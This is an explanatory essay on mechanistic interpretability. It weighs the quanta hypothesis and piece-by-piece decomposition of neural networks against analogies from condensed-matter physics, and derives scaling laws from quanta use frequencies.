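# Can large neural networks be understood by splitting them into discrete learned components?

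## The argument for understanding a network piece by piece

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that take in text and predict how it continues. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the predictions are good, without anyone writing the rules by hand. The people who run this procedure get a working system that they mostly cannot explain. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what computations a network performs by examining its internals.

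Some researchers want to understand networks roughly as physicists came to understand matter, by finding the basic units, studying each one alone, and then building up to the whole. The best-developed version of this approach is Eric Michaud's quanta hypothesis, which says that a network's knowledge and skills come in pieces that it either has or lacks. Critics answer that the behaviour most worth explaining arises from interactions among the parts, so studying the parts separately misses it.

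### What is inside a language model

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are short strings such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies and adds, with a simple nonlinear function in between. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could appear next.

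A network's *parameters*, or weights, are numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Large models have billions or even trillions of them, and after training they stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the intermediate results that the model computes afresh for each input.

*Training* starts from random parameters. The *loss* measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half, about 10 bits if it was one in a thousand, and zero if the model was certain of the right token. A separate algorithm, gradient descent, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of predictions. Ordinary training optimizes for low loss, not for a tidy internal layout.

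Researchers can inspect all these numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers still don't let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. Suppose a model correctly continues "17 + 25 =" with 42. The full record of what it did is an enormous list of multiplications and additions, which a patient person could repeat to get the same answer. But no line of that record shows whether the model added the numbers or had memorised the sum, so the record doesn't help predict how it will continue "18 + 26 =". An explanation has to be far shorter than the record and still correctly predict the model's responses to prompts that nobody has tried.

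So researchers look for units larger than a single number and smaller than the whole network. Neurons, the individual positions in a layer's list of activations, are one candidate, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. A better candidate is the *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction in the space those activations span. Ziming Liu, a physicist who worked with Michaud at MIT, gives colour as an example in *Seeing is Believing with MIT's Ziming Liu*, a 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He says there is presumably a direction for colour among the numbers that stand for words, but in an ordinary network it need not line up with any one neuron, and there are infinitely many directions to search.

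The search is harder still because of *superposition*, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. For example, the activations of two neurons form a plane, where only two directions can be perpendicular, but a network could fit in three features by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −1/2, so ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. When all three are equally active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active together. A space with thousands of dimensions can fit far more directions than dimensions, with only slight overlap between them.

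A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying the word that followed it. *Component* here means any learned part into which a researcher divides a network, by any method, whether it is a feature, a circuit or a group of weights.

### Six premises

Stated in full, the case for understanding a network through its components needs six premises.

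1. The network's computation divides into components.
2. The network learns each component wholly or not at all.
3. Researchers can find the components, and there is a fact about which ones they are.
4. Researchers can study the components apart, because few of them act on any one input and those few interact weakly.
5. Explanations of the components combine into an explanation of the whole.
6. The components are few enough, or cheap enough to read, for someone to finish the work.

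Suppose a model was trained only on text containing number sequences, repeated names and brackets, and so learned to count, copy and close brackets. Premise 1 is true of this model if its computation consists of separate parts, something like a counter, a copier and a bracket-closer.

Suppose a second researcher divides the same weights into a part that continues patterns and a part that repeats earlier text, and predicts the model's output just as well as the first. The model can clearly be divided, but this case casts doubt on the second half of premise 3, that there is a fact about which components the model has.

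Premise 4 could fail less obviously if one component relies on another. After "(((a)", the model has two brackets left to close, so the bracket-closer needs a count of the open ones. It may get that count from the same counter that handles number sequences. If so, removing the counter would disrupt bracket-closing as well as number sequences, and a researcher who studied the bracket-closer alone would find that it depends on a number computed elsewhere.

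Premise 5 is needed even with a perfect account of all three components. After "(7, 8, 9", the counter makes a continuation to 10 more likely, and the bracket-closer makes ")" more likely. The network's prediction depends on the relative strength of these two effects, which can't be determined from either component alone.

Premise 6 is trivial for three components, but reading a million at one hour each would take a person about 500 working years. That estimate assumes that interactions between components are weak enough to ignore. A million components form roughly 500 billion pairs, which would be too many to study by hand if the pairs also needed study, so premise 6 depends mostly on premise 4.

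Quanta Magazine reports that even with strong evidence that a concept is located in one part of a model, researchers can sometimes change the model's information about it by editing another part. Some models contain many separate clusters of parts that do exactly the same thing. In others, when researchers switched off one part, different parts changed their behaviour and performed its function. Removing a component to see what breaks, the most natural way to find out what it does, can therefore give a misleading answer, though none of this is evidence that networks lack components.

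### All-or-nothing learning is a separate claim

Premise 2 is the only one of the six that concerns how a network learned rather than the finished network. Two training runs of the small model could learn to close brackets in different ways and still finish with exactly the same weights. In the first, accuracy at closing brackets might stay at chance for ten thousand steps and then become nearly perfect within a hundred. In the second, the model might first learn to close brackets that opened two tokens ago, later do so at a distance of five, and reach fifty only near the end of training. A researcher who received only the final weights could not tell which history produced them, and the prospects for dividing, isolating and explaining the components would be identical.

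A network might also acquire an ability suddenly but carry it out with weights it uses for everything else, so abrupt learning is at most a hint that a separable component exists.

Premise 2 adds a way to count what a network has learned. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) represents a network's knowledge as a string of bits, with a 1 for each piece it has learned and a 0 for each it has not. If the small model has learned to count and copy but cannot yet close brackets, its state is fully described by 110. If learning is gradual, one bit per piece is not enough, because the description must also cover which brackets the model can handle so far.

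Michaud and colleagues also suppose that some pieces help with more predictions than others, that a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, and that a larger network learns everything a smaller one does, plus more. This ordering lets them derive scaling laws, the regular fall of average loss as networks grow. It would also make interpretability much easier, since an explanation of a small model would remain good as part of the explanation of a large one. But the ordering is an extra assumption on top of all-or-nothing learning, and they allow that scaling might instead completely change what networks learn.

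They also acknowledge doubts about premise 2. They describe the idea that *everything* a model learns is discrete as probably their riskiest assumption, and say that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler account. If that assumption is wrong, the quanta hypothesis is much weaker, but a researcher who only wants to split up a finished network can still do so.

### Who makes the argument

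Michaud did his doctorate in physics at MIT from 2021 to 2025 under Max Tegmark, with a thesis called *Decomposing Deep Neural Network Minds into Parts*. The 2023 paper defines a quantum as an "indivisible computational module" that might retrieve a fact, run an algorithm or provide some other basic skill. The name alludes to Max Planck's packets of energy, but the idea does not involve quantum mechanics. According to the paper, if the hypothesis is correct, then "understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta". Researchers could perhaps translate each quantum into something like computer code, study that code, and eventually run it in place of the network.

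This sentence states the whole argument very briefly. A list of quanta explains the network only if someone can also explain each item and how the items work together (premises 4 and 5). The paper acknowledges a weakness in its model, which treats quanta as independent. The authors suspect that a hierarchy, in which some quanta depend on others, might be more accurate. The bracket-closer that relies on a count made elsewhere would be an example of such dependence. The introduction is more guarded, naming two assumptions that, if true, would make the authors more optimistic about understanding large models: that a model decomposes into parts of which only a few matter on any given input, and that similar structures recur in models of different sizes.

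Liu states the strategy most plainly, hoping in the interview that networks can be "decomposed into different modules and we divide and conquer". But Liu does not assume that ordinary networks can be split this way. On Liu's account, evolution favors modular brains because short connections save energy, while artificial networks are under no such pressure. To create that pressure, Liu, Tegmark and a colleague gave every neuron a position in space and added a penalty to the loss that grew with the size and length of each connection.

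In one test the network had four inputs and two outputs, and each output depended on a different pair of inputs. After training under the penalty, the network had split into two parts with no connections between them. One part used only five active neurons to compute the square of one number plus a sine of another. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, admitted to not understanding how this small component worked even after looking at its diagram. Liu could explain the squaring. Near zero, the nonlinear function in each neuron is approximately z/2 + z²/4. If one neuron receives z and another receives −z, adding their outputs cancels the first terms and leaves z²/2. The clean split helped researchers identify which part to study, but they still needed mathematics to understand how it worked.

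Another of Liu's networks did clock arithmetic, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. It nearly always formed three parallel modules. Each module alone got some sums wrong, but the last layer combined their results and got every sum right. Liu first compared this to a majority vote but, when questioned, preferred to call it cooperation, because the modules had come to depend on each other during training. Premise 1 looks secure in this network, but premise 4 looks much less so, because someone who studied one module by itself would find a faulty method of addition.

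Other researchers arrived at similar views from outside physics. In 2020, Chris Olah, whose work gave the study of circuits much of its vocabulary, used the microscope as a model and proposed examining individual neurons and connections before trying to explain a whole network. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) starts from the idea that a network might be a computer program with several steps, and observes that reading it this way seems to require parts independent enough to understand in isolation. In 2025, Lee Sharkey, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and colleagues described the goal as a map from a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand. They cautioned that nobody yet knows how best to divide a network into separate mechanisms, or whether it has them.

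Many of these people are motivated by safety. Liu recalls that Tegmark turned the MIT group towards interpretability because, as physicists, they thought people must fully understand a system before they can fully control it.

Physics may not support the strategy, since physicists themselves have disputed it. Most famously, Philip Anderson denied that knowing the basic laws lets anyone rebuild the behaviour of the whole. Liu (2026), in *What's the difference*, a blog post on AI and physics, replies that AI is the easier case. Physicists cannot be sure that their smallest particles are the smallest, whereas the people who build a network know its neurons, weights and training rule completely, and nothing outside the system interferes. Liu concludes that explanations of large-scale behaviour in terms of small-scale mechanisms must exist. The argument is right but limited, because the list of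 multiplications behind "17 + 25 =" already counts as such an explanation. Liu grants that these explanations are not always useful, and lists how to define circuits and modules among the open technical questions. Liu also writes, "I still have no clue how to answer this question", about how to connect one level of description with the next, and expects the answer to come from more experiments.

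## How physics goes from atoms to solids

Physicists know the laws that atoms obey, but they make progress in explaining a solid by finding different units, which exist only while the atoms are together. They mostly don't explain solids piece by piece, even though that strategy is supposed to come from physics.

### Reduction without reconstruction

Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, distinguished reductionism from constructionism. Reductionism, which he fully accepted, is the belief that everything, including living bodies and minds, obeys the same fundamental laws. Constructionism is the further belief that someone could start from those laws and "reconstruct the universe". Anderson thought that many physicists moved from the first belief to the second without noticing. For example, he had heard a leading materials scientist tell a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter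 physics (the study of solids and liquids) that few or no such problems remained.

Anderson arranged the sciences in a hierarchy in which chemistry obeys the laws of many-body physics, cell biology obeys those of molecular biology, and so on up to the social sciences. But he denied that any science is just an application of the one below it. *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity*, a later discussion of the hierarchy, explains that this is because "obey" and "determine" are not synonyms. For example, every game of chess obeys the rules, but nobody can learn from the rules which openings are strong.

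Anderson's simplest case is ammonia, which chemists describe as a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is slightly negative and the hydrogens are slightly positive, so the pyramid should have a negative end and a positive end, which physicists call an electric dipole. But as a graduate student Anderson was learning that no stationary state, meaning a state that doesn't change with time, has an electric dipole. The pyramid isn't stationary, because the nitrogen tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens and turns the pyramid inside out roughly 30 billion times a second. The stationary state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse, in which their dipoles cancel.

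Heavier molecules behave differently under the same laws. Hydrogen phosphide, also a pyramid, has twice the mass of ammonia and inverts at a tenth of the rate. Nobody has seen phosphorus trifluoride invert, though in theory it eventually would. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts. So a physicist has to account for the mixture when describing ammonia and ignore it when describing sugar. Anderson challenges the reader to predict ammonia's inversion from quantum mechanics without using the pyramid, even though no stationary state has that shape. Someone who had only the equations would have to think of the pyramid first.

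Superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance, took much longer to explain. According to Anderson, physicists had every fundamental law they needed 30 years before they explained it. This weakens Liu's argument that complete knowledge of a network's workings makes AI the easier case, because physicists had equally complete knowledge of the relevant laws for those 30 years.

A network's behavior is easier to compute than that of ordinary matter. Laughlin and Pines's *The Theory of Everything* (2000) gives the equation that governs ordinary matter. It needs only Planck's constant and the charges and masses of electrons and nuclei, but nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. If describing the quantum state of one particle takes 1,000 numbers, describing ten takes 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰. A computer carries out a language model's whole calculation every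 time the model produces a token, but AI researchers lack concepts like the pyramid that would let a person follow that calculation.

Anderson concludes that the relationship between a system and its parts is "intellectually a one-way street". He expects synthesis, working upwards from the parts, to be almost impossible, but thinks analysis, working downwards from the whole, can be fruitful. For instance, he doubts that Brian Josephson would have discovered the Josephson effect, an interference effect in superconductors, if nobody had understood what happens inside a superconductor. He also says that biology gained much when genetics was reduced to biochemistry. Of the six premises, Anderson's essay fits best with the first, that the whole divides into parts, and worst with the fifth, that explanations of the parts combine into an explanation of the whole.

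The superconductivity case is slightly more favorable to synthesis, since physicists did eventually succeed, but they were explaining something that experimenters had already found. Laughlin and Pines think that a person with the equations but no experiments could not work out the rules that govern such states of matter. Interpretability researchers can do experiments, because they can run the whole network as often as they like.

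### A chain of atoms joined by springs

A standard textbook model of a solid shows how physicists handle parts they cannot treat separately. The smallest version has two atoms of mass *m* between two walls. A spring connects each atom to the wall beside it, and a third spring connects the atoms to each other. All three springs have the same stiffness *K*, the force a spring exerts per unit of stretch.

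Let u₁ and u₂ be the distances the atoms have moved from their resting places. The force on atom 1 is −2Ku₁ + Ku₂, which depends on the position of atom 2, so we can't work out the motion of atom 1 alone. The force on atom 2 is −2Ku₂ + Ku₁. Adding the two forces gives −K(u₁ + u₂), so the sum of the positions behaves like a single mass on a single spring. Subtracting them gives −3K(u₁ − u₂), so the difference behaves like a mass on a stiffer spring. The sum oscillates at frequency √(K/m) and the difference at √(3K/m), and neither affects the other, even though the atoms interact as strongly as before.

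The same trick works for a long row of *N* atoms, with a spring between each pair of neighbours. Let *a* be the distance between neighbours at rest and uₙ the displacement of atom number *n*. The springs on either side of this atom give

m × (acceleration of atom n) = K(uₙ₊₁ + uₙ₋₁ − 2uₙ).

Each atom's equation contains the positions of its neighbours, whose equations contain the positions of theirs, and so on along the row. Suppose, though, that the displacements form a wave, uₙ = A cos(kna − ωt). Here *A* is the height of the wave, *t* is time, ω is the frequency (in radians per second) and *k* is the wavenumber, which is 2π divided by the wavelength. For any such wave, trigonometry gives

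uₙ₊₁ + uₙ₋₁ = 2 cos(ka) uₙ.

Substituting this removes the neighbours from the equation. The force on the atom becomes −2K(1 − cos ka)uₙ, which equals −4K sin²(ka/2)uₙ. Each atom therefore moves as if a single spring of stiffness 4K sin²(ka/2) tied it to its resting place. A mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *S* oscillates at frequency √(S/m), so

ω = 2√(K/m) |sin(ka/2)|.

The formula gives a frequency close to zero for very long waves, because neighbours move almost together and the springs hardly stretch. The frequency reaches its maximum of 2√(K/m) in the shortest possible wave, which has a wavelength of 2a and makes neighbours move in opposite directions.

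If the two ends of the row are joined to form a ring, which avoids complications at the edges, any motion of the row is a sum of *N* independent waves of this kind. A thousand coupled equations for a thousand atoms become a thousand separate equations for waves, and one formula gives all their frequencies. In quantum mechanics, each wave gains or loses energy in steps proportional to its frequency, and physicists call one step a *phonon*. A phonon behaves much like a particle, but it doesn't belong to any one atom, since every atom can take part in every wave. Features in a neural network may similarly not belong to any one neuron. In Liu's example, colour could have its own direction without having its own neuron.

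Changing variables from atoms to waves gives better predictions of how much heat a solid can absorb. In 1907 Albert Einstein assumed that each atom in a solid vibrates independently at the same frequency. In the chain, this amounts to holding an atom's neighbours still, which gives √(2K/m) for every atom and misses the range of frequencies from zero to 2√(K/m). Einstein's model was a great advance, but it predicted that a solid's heat capacity would vanish too quickly at low temperatures, where there isn't enough energy to excite a vibration of that frequency. Real solids still have long, slow waves that can absorb the heat. In 1912 Peter Debye counted those waves and correctly found that the heat capacity of an insulating crystal falls as the cube of the temperature at low temperatures.

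Real bonds between atoms are not perfect springs. Their force includes small extra terms, the first of which is *g* times the square of the stretch. When two waves pass through the same spring, this square contains the product of the two, which pushes on a third wave. In terms of particles, two phonons can merge into one, or one can split into two. When *g* times the stretch is much smaller than *K*, the effect is weak, and physicists can start from independent phonons and add the collisions as a correction. They need this correction because a crystal with perfect springs would not expand when heated, and its phonons would carry heat without colliding. With large enough stretches, a phonon would break up within a few oscillations and would no longer be much use as a unit.

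The fourth premise, that researchers can study components separately because they interact weakly, is thus approximately true of phonons but false of atoms in the same solid. Whether a system has weakly interacting parts depends on how researchers divide it. But a physicist could not have found the phonons by studying one atom, however carefully, because phonons depend on the stiffness *K* between pairs of atoms and on the regular spacing of the whole row.

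### Units that exist only in the whole

Phonons also show that studying a part alone can mean either studying it inside the whole system or removing it first. Morrison (2006), in *Emergence, Reduction, and Theoretical Principles*, points out that a phonon carries momentum and energy and interacts by simple rules that experimenters can check, yet has no meaning once the crystal is taken apart, because an isolated atom has no sound. Physicists study individual phonons inside an intact crystal, for example by firing neutrons at it and measuring how much energy and momentum each neutron loses. The equivalent for a network would be studying one component while the rest keeps running. Cutting the component out first is a different experiment, and it could fail even if the component is real.

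Phonons also helped to explain superconductivity. According to Morrison, they supply the attraction between electrons that makes conventional superconductors work. So even this famous success in explaining a metal's behaviour from its atoms relied partly on a unit that physicists had already found at a higher level, rather than going directly from one to the other.

The Soviet physicist Lev Landau showed that many metals behave as if they contained weakly interacting particles, now called *quasiparticles*, even though their electrons are enormously numerous and repel one another strongly. A quasiparticle is roughly an electron together with the disturbance it causes among the electrons around it. It has an electron's charge but can have a very different mass. Quasiparticles interact weakly because of the other electrons in the metal. No two electrons can occupy the same quantum state, and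 in a cold metal nearly all the low-energy states are full. A quasiparticle with slightly more energy than the rest therefore has very few empty states to scatter into, so it rarely scatters. An experimenter who studied just two electrons in an empty box would see them repel each other and might wrongly conclude that the electrons in a metal could never act independently.

Some units that appear in a large system don't resemble its parts. Morrison describes the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which many electrons acting together produce particles with exactly a third or a fifth of an electron's charge, although no electron has split.

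Laughlin and Pines also emphasise how little these states of matter depend on microscopic detail. At low energies, the only vibrations in an ordinary insulating crystal are sound waves, whatever the crystal is made of. The spring chain has the same property. When the wavelength is much longer than the spacing, sin(*ka*/2) is almost exactly *ka*/2, so the frequency is *a*√(*K*/*m*) times *k* and all long waves travel at the speed *a*√(*K*/*m*). Doubling both the mass of the atoms and the stiffness of the springs leaves this speed unchanged. A physicist can therefore predict how sound travels through a solid after measuring a single number, without knowing which atoms it contains. But as Laughlin and Pines say, measuring a crystal's sound reveals little about its atomic structure.

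Laughlin and Pines draw a much stronger conclusion from such cases, that there is no deductive link between the two levels. Experimenters can measure certain quantities in superconductors with extreme precision, and Laughlin and Pines argue that no approximate calculation from the underlying equation could predict an exact value. They attribute the exactness to "higher organizing principles". Morrison argues more carefully that physicists need a detailed theory of the electrons to explain how superconductivity comes about and at what temperature, but that its exact properties follow from a general principle and would stay the same even if the detailed theory changed greatly.

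Such a link does sometimes exist. In the spring chain, anyone can follow the steps from springs to sound. Laughlin and Pines accept that the steps are sometimes visible, and their best evidence for the stronger claim comes from harder materials. They describe the cuprates, ceramics that superconduct at unusually high temperatures, as the problem that had received more attention than any other in recent physics, with less concrete success. By 2000, physicists had studied the cuprates for over a decade without finding a simple set of units that explained them. The strategy of looking for such units could fail for other complicated systems too, because nothing guarantees that every one has them.

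### Few kinds of part, or many

A gram of table salt contains about 10²² sodium ions and as many chloride ions, but only these two kinds of part. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) recalls that the whole diversity of solid matter once seemed reducible to one theory of how electrons fill energy bands, plus a few elementary defects such as dislocations and grain boundaries. A large neural network may instead have a million components of a million different kinds, with one storing the capital of Peru, another closing brackets and a third recognising sarcasm.

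This is the most important difference between a crystal and a network. In the spring chain, three numbers, *K*, *m* and *a*, determined the frequencies of all the waves, and a fourth, *g*, determined the strength of every collision between them. A researcher with a million different network components has no such formula. Each component needs its own explanation, and if the interactions matter, each of the 500 billion pairs could have its own strength.

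Suppose every atom in the chain had a different mass and every spring a different stiffness. The chain would still have independent vibrations, because each force would still be proportional to the displacements. But they would not be regular waves, and a computer would have to find them from the complete list of masses and stiffnesses. Many would involve only a short stretch of the chain. Anderson, who did pioneering work on this effect, notes that disorder can give a material completely different properties from those of a regular crystal with a few impurities. In a neural network, the parts differ and the layers also contain functions whose outputs are far from proportional to their inputs, so the mathematics of the chain does not guarantee that the network has anything like independent vibrations.

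Networks may have a compensating advantage. Michaud and colleagues hope that only a few of a network's parts matter on any one input, whereas every atom in the chain can take part in every wave. If they are right, most pairs of parts would rarely be active together, and researchers could usually ignore those pairs. The success of solid-state physics is not evidence that they are right, so researchers would have to establish this by studying networks.

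Michaud draws comparisons with Planck's packets of energy, the periodic table and genes, but not with solids. The physicist Surya Ganguli comes closer. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) describes how physicists developed tools for matter made of many interacting atoms, to answer questions such as why metals conduct, and then asks how intelligence arises from many unintelligent neurons. Ganguli proposes analysing the neurons and weights collectively rather than one by one. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an online essay, likewise presents physics as an alternative to dissecting a model. Its example is a gas, whose countless molecules physicists can describe with a few variables such as pressure and temperature. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025), however, uses the word "atoms" for the basic units of representation that it proposes in place of neurons.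 People who compare networks with bulk matter can therefore reach opposite conclusions from people who want to find a network's atoms.

In his 1972 essay, Anderson wrote that there may be "no useful parallel" between how complexity appears in the simplest many-body systems and how it appears in biology and culture. The one exception he allowed was that a system is generally easier to analyze into its parts than to predict from them.

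Genes are the best of Michaud's three comparisons for a network with many kinds of component. Planck's packets show only that something can come in discrete amounts. The periodic table has just over a hundred elements, few enough for chemists to study each one thoroughly. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, most of them different from one another, and biologists have had to study them largely one by one. The complete list of genes was very useful, but it did not explain how a body develops, because that depends on which genes are active in which cells and on how their products affect one another.

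## Quanta: learning in all-or-nothing pieces

Michaud and colleagues proposed the quanta hypothesis mainly to explain how networks improve as they grow. If the explanation is right, interpretability researchers might also be able to list the quanta a network has learned and roughly measure how important each one is.

### A smooth average and sudden abilities

By 2022, researchers had two sets of findings about language models of increasing size that were hard to reconcile. The first was that average loss fell as a power law when they added parameters or data. Under a power law, multiplying the size of the network by a fixed factor always removes the same fraction of the *reducible loss*, the part that further scaling could in principle remove. Michaud and colleagues cite an early study that measured an exponent of 0.076 for parameters. With that exponent, increasing the parameters tenfold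 removes about 16% of the reducible loss, whether the network grows from a million parameters to ten million or from a billion to ten billion.

The second set concerned particular abilities. On some tasks, such as arithmetic, small models failed almost completely while models above a certain size succeeded, a pattern called emergence with scale. Critics replied that some of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. But if even a few were real, nobody could predict from the smooth loss curve when the next one would come.

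The two findings are compatible if average loss reflects many separate abilities, each learned suddenly. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested this in 2022 after training a tiny network to add five-digit numbers. The loss on each digit of the answer dropped sharply at a different time, so the total loss fell in a series of bumps. Nanda speculated that a large model learns so many circuits that the bumps combine into a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues say this conjecture strongly influenced their work.

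Blurring explains why the curve is smooth, but not why it is a power law. If every ability were equally useful and the network learned them at a steady rate, the loss would fall in a straight line until the network had learned them all. To get a power law, Michaud and colleagues needed an assumption about how useful the different abilities are.

### From use frequencies to loss

The hypothesis holds that networks learn each quantum completely or not at all, and learn the most useful quanta first. It also assumes that the frequencies with which the quanta are used follow a power law.

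Number the quanta from the most used to the least used, and let *p*ₖ be the share of predictions on which quantum number *k* helps. The assumption then gives

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1).

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes them add up to 1. If α is 0.5, the constant is about 2.61, so the first quantum helps with 38% of predictions, the fourth with about 5% and the hundredth with 0.04%.

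Two simplifications make the loss easy to calculate. Each prediction depends on a single quantum, and learning that quantum always lowers the loss on such a prediction from *b* to *a*. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta therefore has average loss

L = a(p₁ + … + pₙ) + b(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …).

Because the frequencies add up to 1, this is the same as

L = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …).

The second bracket is the share of predictions that need a quantum the network lacks. When *n* is large, an integral approximates this sum well. The integral of k^−(α+1) from *n* to infinity is n^−α/α, so

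L ≈ L∞ + C n^−α, where L∞ = a and C = (b − a)/(α ζ(α+1)).

Suppose α is 0.5 and learning a quantum lowers the loss from 5 bits to 1 on each prediction that needs it. After 100 quanta, just under 8% of predictions still need a quantum the network hasn't learned, and the average loss is about 1.31 bits. After 10,000 quanta, the share is just under 0.8% and the average is about 1.03 bits. Learning 100 times as many quanta cuts the reducible loss tenfold, from 0.31 bits to 0.03. The average falls smoothly even though the loss on any one prediction is always either 5 bits or 1.

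Equal gains are unrealistic, because a model probably does worse on predictions that need an unlearned rare quantum than on those that need an unlearned common one. Michaud and colleagues tested this case by assuming that an untrained model guesses each token according to its overall frequency. If learning a quantum then makes the prediction perfect, rare quanta save more bits than common ones, and the formula gains a term proportional to n^−α log n, but the curve is still close to a power law. If learning a quantum instead multiplies the probability of the right token by a fixed factor, every quantum saves the same number of bits and the power law is exact again.

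The assumption that each prediction depends on one quantum matters more. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a prediction *monogenic* if it depends on one quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, and *polygenic* if it depends on several. The earlier example of "(7, 8, 9", where a counter and a bracket-closer both affect the next token, is polygenic. The formula still holds if each quantum lowers the loss by its own fixed amount regardless of the others, but not if one quantum is useless without another.

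### From quanta to parameters and data

Researchers know how many parameters and examples they used to train a model, but not how many quanta (*n*) it learned. Michaud and colleagues therefore need further assumptions to relate *n* to something they can measure.

To relate loss to network size, they assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *c*, and that the network has enough data and training time to fill its capacity. A network with *N* parameters then learns n = N/c quanta, and the reducible loss is proportional to N^−α. If rarer quanta took up more parameters than common ones, the exponent would be smaller than α.

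For data, they assume that capacity is plentiful and that a network needs to see τ examples of a quantum to learn it, with the same τ for every quantum. A training set of *D* examples contains about D pₖ that use quantum number *k*. The last quantum that the network learns is the one that only just reaches the threshold:

D pₙ = τ, so n is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)).

Putting this into the loss formula gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.5 and a threshold of 100 examples, learning the first 100 quanta takes about 260,000 training examples, and learning the first 10,000 takes about 260 million. Cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes 100 times the parameters but 1,000 times the data, because each new quantum is rarer than the last and training takes more text to include enough examples of it.

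The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time it takes to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often the quantum is used. That is plausible because a quantum that helps on few predictions contributes little to the average gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights.

Setting α = 0.5 makes scaling look far easier than it is for language models. If the exponent of 0.076 is α, cutting reducible loss tenfold requires about 14 trillion times as many quanta.

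In this model, parameters and data each limit how many quanta a network can learn, and only the tighter limit matters. A network with room for 10,000 quanta but only 260,000 examples would learn 100, and doubling its size would not increase that number. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not follow this rule strictly, since larger ones learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives the same two exponents and proposes a formula in which parameters and the amount of unique text jointly limit the number of quanta. The benefit of enlarging a model then depends on how much unique text is available, because repeating the same text does not add rare skills missing from it.

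Michaud restated the hypothesis in an essay in January 2026, and other researchers use it to reason about model design. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, starts from the finding that a mixed architecture can solve certain artificial tasks that an ordinary one cannot. Because this difference is yes-or-no while average loss improves gradually, the paper uses the quantization model to explain how an advantage on discrete tasks could make loss fall faster with scale.

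### A learner that only memorises

Two years before the quanta paper, Hutter (2021) derived the data exponent in *Learning Curve Theory* from a learner that only memorises. Each example contains one feature, such as a word, which alone determines the right answer. The learner stores every example in a table. It answers correctly if it has seen the feature before and makes an error otherwise.

Suppose feature k has frequency pₖ. The learner makes an error on it if the feature comes up now, with probability pₖ, and was absent from all D earlier examples, with probability (1 − pₖ)^D. The expected error is therefore the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ)^D over all features. The learner has almost certainly seen any feature much more common than 1/D and missed any feature much rarer. So the border between known and unknown features lies near pₖ = 1/D, which is the rule D pₙ = τ with a threshold of one example.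 If the frequencies fall as k^(−(α+1)), the error falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

Hutter wanted to explain why the error of neural networks falls so slowly as the amount of data D grows. The error of statistical models with a fixed number of parameters typically falls as 1/√D or 1/D, but researchers measured exponents below one half for neural networks. Hutter conjectured that any explanation must involve data of unlimited complexity, so that there is always something left to learn. Unlimited complexity is not enough by itself, because when the frequencies fall exponentially with *k* instead of as a power law, the error falls roughly as 1/D, much faster than in most experiments.

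The clearest evidence for power-law frequencies comes from words. The most common English word appears about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third, a regularity called Zipf's law. Hutter tested the theory on the first 20,469 words of a book, and a power law fitted the memoriser's error reasonably well, but not perfectly. However, words are not quanta, and word frequencies do not measure how often a piece of knowledge is needed to predict text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) uses a chain of assumptions to get from word frequencies to the growth of vocabulary in longer texts, then to the growth of information, and finally to scaling laws. It leaves open why the information in language grows as a power law.

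Hutter calls the memoriser "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, although he believes it captures a true reason for the scaling laws. It leaves out the size of the network, and it cannot generalise to a feature it has never seen. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's data with data generated by nested rules, where no single feature gives the answer. Michaud and colleagues added network size to the theory and raised the threshold for learning from one sighting to many, which makes the loss curve less random. They also tested the revised theory on neural networks.

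### Five hundred small tasks

The main test used an artificial problem called *multitask sparse parity*. A network receives 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits, one for each of 500 subtasks, and exactly one of them is on, to indicate which subtask the network must do. The other 100 are random task bits. Each subtask has its own fixed group of three task bits, and the right answer is the parity of that group, which is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

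For example, subtask 2 might use task bits 4, 31 and 77. If control bit 2 is on and these three bits are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0 because the number of 1s is even. The network has to learn from examples which three bits each subtask uses, out of 161,700 possible groups.

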